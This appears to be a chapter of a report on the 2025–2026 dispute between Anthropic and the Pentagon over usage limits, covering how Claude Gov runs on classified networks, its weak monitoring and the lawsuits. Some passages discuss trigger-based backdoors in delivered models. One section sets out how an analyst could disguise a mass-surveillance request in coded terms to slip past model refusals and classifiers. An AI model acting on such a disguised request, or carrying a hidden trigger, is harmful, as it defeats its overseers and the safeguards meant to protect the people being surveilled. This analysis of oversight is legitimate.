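Such prices cannot cover the cost of running the models. The companies were presumably accepting a loss to get civil servants used to their products before charging full prices, much as software firms offer cheap licences to universities. The government could try several models for very little money.

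On 9 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, launched GenAI.mil, a website meant to give about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened with Google's Gemini, seven years after Google decided to leave Maven, and the Pentagon later added Grok and ChatGPT. Earlier military projects had mostly given AI to specialists, but GenAI.mil was also available to staff such as Army clerks for routine tasks like drafting memos.

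The Pentagon wanted suppliers on GenAI.mil to accept "all lawful uses" of their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Anthropic, which had been discussing the site since the autumn, would not agree without exceptions.

### Officials at the labs, executives in uniform

General Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after retiring from the NSA. OpenAI said his knowledge of cybersecurity would help it protect its systems, which foreign spies had strong reasons to attack. Edward Snowden called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights. OpenAI also hired Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, to lead its national security work.

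Anthropic took on several people from the Biden administration. Elizabeth Kelly was directing the AI Safety Institute when it signed the testing agreement with Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan had been Biden's AI adviser. In August 2025 the company set up an advisory council that included former senators and former senior defence and intelligence officials.

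These people knew how the government worked, but the administration they knew best had left office. Trump officials complained about Anthropic's Biden-era hires and treated them as evidence that the company opposed the president. Former officials can explain an agency's needs to a lab, but after a change of administration they may make it harder for the lab to get officials to listen.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had previously run research at OpenAI. The ceremony took place three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement. No evidence links Weil's commission to that award, which officials must have been preparing for some time. Still, an officer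 who advises the Army on technology while working for one of its suppliers has a conflict of interest.

### The reasons they gave

The labs mostly justified military work by appealing to democracy and competition with China. In July 2024 Sam Altman urged the United States to ensure that "democratic AI" prevailed over "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). In October OpenAI wrote that AI could help democracies protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent conflicts. Clegg warned that China was racing to develop open models of its own, and wanted the world to build on American ones.

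This is a good argument for letting a democratic government have capable AI, but it doesn't establish how the government should use that AI. Someone who accepts the argument could still think that soldiers should not use a chatbot to select targets, or that the FBI should not use one to watch protesters.

OpenAI also hoped to gain influence, and said it wanted to help set norms for the use of AI in national security. Microsoft had made much the same argument for its military work in 2018. The argument is stronger for labs than it was for Google's engineers on Maven, because a lab that sells its own model can put limits in the contract. Anthropic did so, and the Pentagon worked within those limits for more than a year, but a supplier keeps its influence only while the customer is willing to accept it.

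The companies had commercial reasons too. Lazzaro (2024) described OpenAI pitching its products to the military and doubted that its remaining ban on weapons would keep its models out of deadly operations. Fortune (2024) reported that military work with generative AI was still mostly small projects and tests in late 2024, but could become a huge business. Meyer (2024) argued in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta had a particular interest in defending free models. Officials might restrict Llama if they came to see it as helping China, but they would be less likely to do so once American forces depended on it.

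The Brennan Center, a legal research group at New York University, was more concerned about the government than about the companies' motives. It considered the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and feared that Trump would weaken them further. The companies could cite their own usage policies as an additional safeguard, but they could change those policies without outside approval, as OpenAI had just done.

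### What they were already arguing about

Most of the public disputes of 2025 were between Anthropic and the Trump administration, and few concerned weapons. Amodei criticised the administration's approach to exports of advanced chips to China and wanted tighter controls. In July the administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, to China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's AI adviser, argued that selling chips abroad would keep other countries reliant on American technology. Both men wanted the United States to beat China at AI, but they disagreed about whether China should be able to buy the chips.

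Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about regulation. In the spring, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic lobbied against the measure, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times opinion article, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the company agreed with the administration on much of AI policy, and quoted Vice-President JD Vance approvingly. OpenAI was closer to the White House on this issue and had asked it in March for relief from state rules.

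The third disagreement, over surveillance, most resembled the later dispute with the Pentagon. By September 2025 Anthropic had refused to let contractors for federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, use Claude for some surveillance tasks. Officials complained that Anthropic had banned "domestic surveillance" without defining it, and suspected that the company applied the rule according to its politics. OpenAI's policy forbade only "unauthorized" monitoring, which allowed police to do any monitoring that was legal.

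The officials had a point about the wording, since an investigator with a warrant could reasonably ask whether reading a suspect's messages counted as domestic surveillance. Anthropic's answer would have been easier to defend if the policy had specified what counted, but a more precise rule would still have stopped agencies from doing some legal work.

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons do not seem to have damaged its standing at the Pentagon at the time. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Outside the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic heard only praise from its government customers about how well Claude worked.

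## How a commercial model is run on a classified network

A security clearance let Anthropic's staff handle secrets, but running Claude on a classified network also took a special version of the model, other companies' computers and a round of testing by the customer. Once Claude was running there, Anthropic could not see what anyone asked it.

Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took most of the technical facts in its August order from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, particularly Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads the company's public sector business. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing itself as powerless, the account is probably right, because the Pentagon knows its own networks and had strong reason to contradict Ramasamy but did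 not.

### Clearing the company and the cloud

Only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Anthropic said in a later statement that the Pentagon and other security agencies use Claude for work that includes simulation and cyber operations.

Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance as a company after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared individual employees. Cleared staff can discuss a classified problem with the agency that has it, but they still need that agency's permission to look at its network. Vetting of this kind gives the government much more information about a company's owners, staff and security than about how its model behaves.

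To authorise a cloud service, the government assesses the computers it runs on. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) grades cloud services as Low, Moderate or High by how much harm a breach would do. The Pentagon has its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, such as medical records or technical drawings that the government keeps from the public without classifying them. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

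In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest grades for unclassified work. For classified work, Claude had to run on a partner's separately accredited system, such as Palantir's.

### Delivery, testing and use

A trained model is essentially a huge file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. While Anthropic is training a model on its own computers, it can examine and change any part of it. Anthropic then hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors and has no further part in the deployment.

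The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it for real work. They check its security, give it prompts that resemble the intended tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and with what people would say. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback and requests. The customer can reject a model or ask for a different one, but relies on Anthropic for any retraining.

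The model's weights stay fixed after approval. The district court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Anthropic also cannot read the prompts or send out an update. It has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, states that the company can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

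### What remains of the safeguards

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which makes it refuse some requests. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov keeps the first layer in an altered form. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, so Anthropic trained the government models to handle them. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. An epidemiologist's questions about dangerous diseases presumably look much like a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the CDC thought the restrictions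 malicious or even careless.

Little of the second layer remains. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores, though the Pentagon or its contractors presumably can.

The usage policy still applies, with fewer restrictions, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. After delivery, the company relies on a contract and the model's training to limit use. The model can be trained to refuse requests without any connection to Anthropic, but it cannot check whether an analyst has a warrant or is telling the truth about where data came from. The contract can set precise limits, but nobody can enforce them until someone notices a breach.

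Anthropic has most of its bargaining power when the Pentagon wants a better model than the one it has, because labs release new models several times a year and only Anthropic can supply the next Claude. It has very little between deliveries, while the Pentagon is content with its current model.

### What the Pentagon feared

After the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the usage policy, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum in March 2026 on the dangers of relying on the company. The memorandum became the Pentagon's main justification for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

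The most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael repeated this in a sworn declaration on 17 March, calling such interference "reasonably likely". A second declaration a week later omitted the claim, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The Pentagon never identified any way for Anthropic to reach a model on its networks, so this fear was unfounded for Claude Gov.

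The fear of losing access is more reasonable for models that a lab hosts itself, which is presumably how parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This is a misunderstanding, since the deployed models' weights do not change. Continued testing is still worthwhile because a fixed model's knowledge goes out of date and a new kind of task may expose a weakness that earlier tests missed.

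Hidden flaws are much harder to rule out because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it encountered some rare phrase or situation, and testers who never tried it would approve the model. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing mainly that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

They had no evidence that it had done so or planned to. The Pentagon had tested Claude on the kinds of task it intended to use it for and had begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, but did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the technical argument is a reason for caution about every supplier. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted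 the company.

The courts disagreed about how much that should count. The California judge saw no basis for expecting sabotage. In September, an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals judges pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). They were right that the Pentagon depends on Anthropic, because fixed weights protect it from interference only until it wants a new version.

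Gregory Katsas, one of those judges, had said at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic would probably agree, since it gave Claude's unreliability as a reason for keeping it out of autonomous weapons. But the company thought the answer was to limit how the model was used, while the Pentagon saw its unpredictability as a reason to avoid a supplier it distrusted.

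### A cloud service with the supplier's engineers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, three days before the date on Michael's memorandum. Under the design in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of what it calls its safety stack. This includes classifiers, programs that sort prompts or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which OpenAI can update while the service is running. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

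OpenAI said that this would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting its limits. It criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Claude Gov does rely mainly on them after delivery. If OpenAI's design works as described, the company may notice a forbidden use without anyone reporting it. It can also tighten a classifier without training a new model and having the Pentagon test it again.

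It is unclear how much OpenAI would see. Its announcement did not explain whether its cleared staff could read classified prompts, or whether the classifiers would block a request or only flag it. The arrangement was also still a plan when OpenAI announced it. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that the company's models were not yet available on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. The facts about Claude Gov are firmer because Anthropic had to state them under oath, and its opponent could check them.

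OpenAI also argued that keeping its models in the cloud would prevent the Pentagon from using them to power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model running on the weapon or on a device nearby. This is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays in contact with a headquarters, because a model in a data centre could still help choose the target.

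The design gives OpenAI more technical power over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A supplier that runs and updates the safeguards could, in principle, make the system refuse a task during an operation. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI in the same week that it accused Anthropic of being able to interfere in much the same way, which suggests that its main concern was not who could shut the model off.

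### A prohibited request

Suppose a military analyst has location records that the Pentagon bought from a data broker, and asks a model to list everyone whose phone was at two protests in Chicago, with their home addresses. The request would very probably break Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. It would also break OpenAI's contract, which rules out deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. What happens next depends on how the model is being run.

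| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's announced design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might the model itself refuse? | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic's training for government work left that refusal in place | Yes |
| Could a live safeguard stop the request? | Sometimes | No, the monitor only records a risk score | Possibly |
| Who could learn of it from the system? | Anthropic and the customer | The Pentagon or its contractor | The Pentagon and probably some cleared OpenAI staff |
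| What could the developer do? | Block the customer | Complain, end the contract or withhold the next model | Tighten the classifiers or end the contract |

Anthropic would find out about a particular use of Claude Gov only if a person told it, such as an official, a journalist or someone at a contractor. Such information does get out. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, a use Anthropic could not have learned about from the model.

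OpenAI's cleared engineers might learn of the request sooner, and they could raise it with cleared colleagues or the Pentagon. But secrecy law would bar them from describing it to the public, or even to an OpenAI executive without the right clearance, so the people deciding whether to end the contract might have to rely on a very vague account.

A careful analyst could also get around all three arrangements by replacing the map coordinates with codes and asking which device numbers appear at both site A and site B, and where each device is overnight. The request would contain no reference to protests or Americans, so the model would be unlikely to refuse it and a classifier would be unlikely to flag it. The analyst's own colleagues would be the most likely to recognise it as surveillance, because they know where the records came from.

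## September 2025 to March 2026: the dispute over "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the chatbot website Hegseth launched that December. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop its usage policy and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit, the Pentagon then extended the demand to every present and future deployment of Claude. That included the classified work Claude had been doing under the existing limits for about a year.

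Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, presumably including its 2024 bans on weapons design and disinformation. It kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about these two limits. The emails became public in June 2026 through Anthropic's litigation, so this negotiation is unusually well documented. The meetings are harder to reconstruct, and the two sides still disagree about an important one.

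### A hypothetical missile attack

In early December Michael asked Amodei whether, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, Anthropic would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two versions of Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration said that he told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every contract draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

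Michael later gave the court a similar account. He stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception.

The two sides may be describing the same offer. A supplier that promises to consider exceptions probably thinks it is being flexible, but an officer with a missile minutes away has no time to ask for one. A written exception for missile defence would solve that problem. Anthropic claims it offered one in every draft, which should be easy to check because the Pentagon received the drafts.

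A written exception would not have satisfied Michael. He told Amodei by email that the Pentagon made "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). The software for both is largely the same. A program that can track an incoming missile and decide when to fire could probably do the same with a crewed aircraft, as OpenAI employees pointed out when the company joined Anduril's anti-drone work.

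### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position a rule for every supplier. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum, issued that day, is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force that would have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", presumably meaning models that do not quite behave as people intend.

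Hegseth listed seven projects to set the pace. One was GenAI.mil, which he wanted to offer models "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth did not specify which steps a person would still have to approve.

The part that mattered most to Anthropic is near the end, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

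Anthropic's limits conflicted with this order. No American statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The Pentagon's own policy on them, in place since 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy at any time. In the same memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his new directives. When the Pentagon promised to use Claude only lawfully, it was therefore partly promising to follow rules it writes itself.

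The memorandum left Michael less room to compromise, because any exception for Anthropic would also be an exception to Hegseth's order. He evidently still had some, since he kept exchanging drafts with Amodei for another two months.

### What Amodei and Michael wrote

Michael emailed Amodei in January after weeks of silence, "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei had not changed his view, and in an email on 15 January he defended the two limits. He said they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and that the company was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

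He gave different reasons for each limit. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, it believed AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic's reasons were only partly technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also took the position that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better test scores for a new version of Claude would therefore not change its mind, at least about surveillance.

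Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei tried again on 15 February, writing that some of the company's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject with The New York Times in February. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

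Michael had a conflict of interest. His financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic that had accepted the Pentagon's terms by late February. But his shares don't explain the dispute well, because Hegseth was demanding the same terms from every supplier.

### Claude in Venezuela

In early January, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026). According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), two sources said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations, but Axios could not establish what Claude had done. No Americans died in the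 raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did.

The quarrel was about what happened after the raid. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior administration official, who said that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Anthropic denied discussing any particular operation with the Pentagon. It also said its talks with partners such as Palantir had not gone beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

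According to Albergotti, a senior Palantir executive found the question alarming and told the Pentagon about it. Both accounts could be roughly true, since a question meant as routine can be heard as a complaint. The district court found that the government's evidence did not show whether the Anthropic executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

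The raid did not test either of Anthropic's limits. Amodei told Pentagon officials before the final break that Anthropic had no objection to how they had used Claude, and Michael himself later wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use in question.

It frightened Michael. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he remembers thinking, "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. He took the problem to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one company, whose Claude was then the only frontier model on their classified networks.

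Michael was right to worry about relying on a single supplier, but "all lawful uses" would not have removed the danger he described, because Claude's training could still make it refuse a task that the contract permitted. The raid cannot have caused the Pentagon's original demand, which came months earlier, but it probably made officials angrier and less willing to wait.

### The meeting of 24 February

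By mid-February officials were threatening Anthropic through the press. One said the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand", a remark Anthropic quoted in its complaint. An official also admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because other companies' models "are just behind" in specialised government work.

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. Heck described the meeting in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not suggest Claude was insecure.

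He then gave Anthropic until the end of Friday afternoon to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Congress passed that act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) explains. Its main power lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. Trump and Biden used the act during the Covid pandemic to get medical supplies.

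The act would have been awkward to use here, because the Pentagon already had Claude and did not need priority over other customers. It wanted different terms and possibly a different model. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Hegseth threatened to force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs". An order to train refusals out of Claude would have required a good deal of work from Anthropic's engineers, some of whom were already uneasy about military work, while an order to ignore the usage policy would have required none.

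The act probably does not go that far. The Commerce Department's rules under the act generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a version of Claude without Anthropic's safeguards might qualify. Albergotti thought Anthropic might argue that the act did not apply to software at all. The courts never settled a similar question in the FBI's 2016 case against Apple.

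The threat also drew criticism in Congress, which has to renew the act periodically. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Hegseth never carried out the threat.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. A senior Pentagon official nevertheless told Albergotti that Hegseth would carry out both. A government can reasonably need a product and distrust the company that makes it, as a country might distrust its only gas supplier. The proposed remedies are much harder to reconcile, because if the Pentagon thought Anthropic might sabotage its models, it would have been reckless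 to order the company to build a new one for the Pentagon.

### Two posts on a Friday afternoon

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (Amodei, 2026). The same day he told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had already posted that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026). Michael publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

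At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the 5:01 p.m. deadline officials had set, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE". The Pentagon and other agencies that depended on Claude would have six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

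In a post on X at 5:14 p.m., Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

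Taken literally, the ban on commercial activity could have destroyed Anthropic, because it runs its models on computers rented from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Anthropic's reply that evening, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), said that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a ban and that a designation could affect only work on Pentagon contracts.

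Civilian agencies quickly obeyed the president's order. The GSA ended the $1 deal it had announced six months earlier. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped or suspended their use of Claude within days, although none of them had been part of the dispute. On the night of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The United States went to war with Iran the next day, and its forces kept using Claude.

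### "I think we are very close here"

The formal paperwork came after the announcements. Michael dated his risk memorandum 2 March, three days after Hegseth had publicly called the decision final. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

Michael gave four reasons why Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" problem to an "unacceptable" threat. First, it had insisted on terms stricter than the law. Second, it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which apparently referred to the December conversation about exceptions. Third, it had used the negotiations for public relations and become hostile in the press. Fourth, its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude, by which he meant the exchange with Palantir. None of these reasons is a fault in Claude, and Anthropic disputes the second and fourth.

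On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei again. He said that he had gone over Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and thought the two sides were "very close here", but that he was running out of time. At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter notifying the company that the Pentagon had designated it a risk.

The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, and Amodei told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes a parallel finding that Hegseth made under a second law. Two courts later disagreed about whether his actions were legal.

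Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum of two days earlier, in which he warned of relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He may not have known how far the designation had progressed, or he may have hoped that a signed contract would let Hegseth withdraw it. Either way, he seems to have thought that agreed wording would make Anthropic an acceptable supplier. Better wording would do little to reassure someone who feared sabotage, because a company willing to sabotage a weapon would also be willing to break a contract.

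An internal post by Amodei then made an agreement less likely. He had written it within hours of the announcements on 27 February, and the press published it on 4 March. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said that Anthropic was out of favour partly for not supporting Trump. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the post's tone and described the recent talks as productive. Michael soon said on X that there was "no active" negotiation with the company, according to AIChief, an AI news site. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

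### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's and Trump's insults made it easy to overlook a serious argument that elected officials, rather than an AI company, should decide how the military uses AI. Americans elect the president, and Congress writes the laws that govern the armed forces, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. Michael told Anthropic that the government should have the final say, according to a person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and he publicly called the company's limits "not democratic". People who like those limits might object if a supplier with different politics refused to let a president they support use its model to help defend an ally.

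The Pentagon also needs to know in advance what its tools will do. Officials complained that the two limits had a large grey area and that they could not negotiate with Anthropic over each case. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. The complaint is fair. It is unclear, for example, whether a weapon is "fully autonomous" if a soldier can cancel its attack but does not have to approve it, or whether the answer changes if one soldier supervises 50 such weapons. An officer should not have to settle such questions with a company's lawyers during a battle.

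Michael had another reason for wanting identical terms from every lab. If Claude fails in the middle of an operation, the Pentagon wants to switch to Gemini or Grok, which is hard if each model has its own list of forbidden uses. Ma reported him saying, "I need redundancy." This is probably the best practical argument for a standard clause, but it does not show that the clause has to be "all lawful uses". The Pentagon could also give every lab the same short list of limits.

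### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected on engineering grounds to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It had never trained or tested Claude for this, and it knew that language models make mistakes that are hard to predict. Such a warning does not claim a veto over military operations, just as a helicopter manufacturer does not claim one by warning against flying in ice. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

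A weakness of the comparison is that the manufacturer normally lets the air force decide whether to take the risk. The Pentagon runs its own tests on each version of Claude and might reasonably want to judge the results itself. But civilians near the target would bear much of the risk, and they have no say in the decision.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance is more political, and I think stronger.

 

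American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, but agencies interpret the ruling as not covering data on open sale. For a long time the main protection was that nobody had the staff to study it all. An analyst might need hours to work out one person's habits from a year of location records, but a model could do this for millions of people. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

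One objection is that Congress should change the law, rather than a company doing so by contract. Lawfare, a legal publication, criticised the whole negotiation on these grounds, objecting to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" (quoted by Albergotti). Anthropic could agree with this and still decline to help with surveillance until Congress acted. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from conducting surveillance with other tools.

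Anthropic claimed a right to refuse certain work and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so "veto" was not quite the right word for what it wanted. But a refusal by the only supplier on the classified networks has much the same effect as a veto until a replacement is ready, so Hegseth's complaint had some force in February 2026. The complaint weakened as the Pentagon cleared more labs for classified work.

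### How much they disagreed in practice

The two sides disagreed little about what the Pentagon was actually doing. Anthropic said that its two limits had not affected "a single government mission", and a Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". Michael told Pirate Wires, an online technology publication, that it was "crazy" to portray the Pentagon as wanting mass surveillance. "We're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security," he said.

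These assurances were weaker than they sounded. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Snowden's documents showed that it had collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Pirate Wires also reported that the Pentagon uses commercially obtained data, some of it from American technology companies, to adjust its AI systems and to learn how people generally behave. Michael evidently did not regard this as surveillance. Anthropic might have, depending on how much the data revealed about particular people, and the two sides would have needed a definition of surveillance to find out whether they disagreed.

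Michael did not deny wanting autonomous weapons, and gave the example of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system. Anthropic said its drafts would have allowed it. In practice, the two sides therefore disagreed on weapons mostly about future systems that would attack people without a human decision, and about who would judge when a model was reliable enough to control them.

The disagreement in principle was much larger. If the Pentagon had no plans for the barred uses, the limits would have made little immediate difference to it. But by accepting them, it would have conceded that a supplier may forbid something the law allows, and every other lab could then have asked for its own limits. Anthropic could not rely on officials' stated intentions, because the officials might change their minds or leave office while Claude was still on the Pentagon's networks.

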